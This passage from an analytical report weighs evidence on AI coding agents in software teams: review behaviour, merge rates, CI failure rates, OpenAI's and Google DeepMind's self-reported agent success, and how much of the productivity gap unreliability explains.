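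This somewhat weakens the case that agents make reviewers complacent, which rested partly on the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found. However, Awan's control group may have included AI-written code, because developers can run an agent privately and submit the code under their own names. If many did so, the comparison would understate the agents' effect.

Awan's result also differs from Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews became slower and included more comments. Awan studied public projects, while Chen and Stratton studied companies. This may explain the difference, since companies may have more to lose from a bad change and can pay people to review code thoroughly. Reviewers on other teams may not respond to agents by checking more carefully.

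### How often teams merge agents' pull requests

LinearB, which sells analytics for development teams, examined 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 organisations. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, teams accepted 32.7% of bot-written code and 84.4% of code in the comparison group.

The gap is large enough to matter, but it doesn't measure the difference in quality. Agents may get different tasks from people, and a developer who has spent two days on a change has more reason to see it through than one who spent two minutes asking for it. Agents' pull requests were also longer, with 408 lines at the 75th percentile, compared with 157 for work done without AI. AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times as long for a reviewer to start, so some may have become outdated before anyone read them.

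Merge rates also vary a lot between products and users. Cognition's figure for Devin, 67%, is about twice LinearB's.

A merge rate doesn't show how many changes a team later has to undo, which would be better evidence of silent failures. Hyrax cites the closest figure, from an analysis of 28.7 million automatic runs in 2026 by CircleCI, a company that builds and tests code automatically for its customers. On the main branch, the shared version of the code, only 70.8% of runs succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. For the typical team, activity on separate branches grew 15%, while activity on the main branch fell 7%. This is consistent with agents producing more code that teams can't use. But a run can fail because of a faulty test or a server problem, and the figures don't separate AI-written code from the rest.

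### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report about their own work

AI companies have early access to the best models and employ people who know how to use them, so their records are a useful guide to what agents can do in good conditions. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

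The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A team can plan around a difference that large, but the overall success rate doubled in seven months, so the kinds of work agents do well may soon change.

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A change can need human input even when the agent hasn't failed, for example when an engineer must choose between two designs that the agent could build correctly. The 88% figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which covers only tasks that researchers gave to agents.

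Both companies sell coding agents. OpenAI benefits from appearing to make fast progress, and it has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher. Google DeepMind's figure is less flattering to its products, but it supports the reassuring message that AI isn't yet speeding up its own development very much.

### How much of the gap comes from unreliability

Even if agents never made a mistake, the amount of work teams finish would grow less than the amount of code they produce, because writing and testing code is only part of developing software. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts that part at roughly 25% to 35% of the work. The rest includes understanding what users need, reviewing, debugging, meetings and documentation.

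If a team spends 30% of its time writing and testing code, and a perfectly reliable agent halves that time, the team can finish about 18% more work (1 / 0.85). If coding took no time, the team could finish about 43% more. Chen and Stratton's November estimate of 13.7% isn't far below 18%, so unreliability probably explains less of the gap between extra code and finished work than the size of that gap suggests.

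Some of these other limits still depend partly on reliability. Review and debugging take time partly because code is often wrong, so a team that could trust an agent's work would need less of both. Deciding what to build and persuading people to use it would take just as long.

If bad drafts are a major cause of the bottleneck, better models should ease it, but there is little sign of this so far. In Chen and Stratton's August version, comments per pull request rose 35% after companies adopted agents. In the November version, which has five more months of data, the rise was 38.6%. Both figures are averages over the whole period since adoption, so a recent improvement would not show in them. Neither version covers the models released since August 2026.
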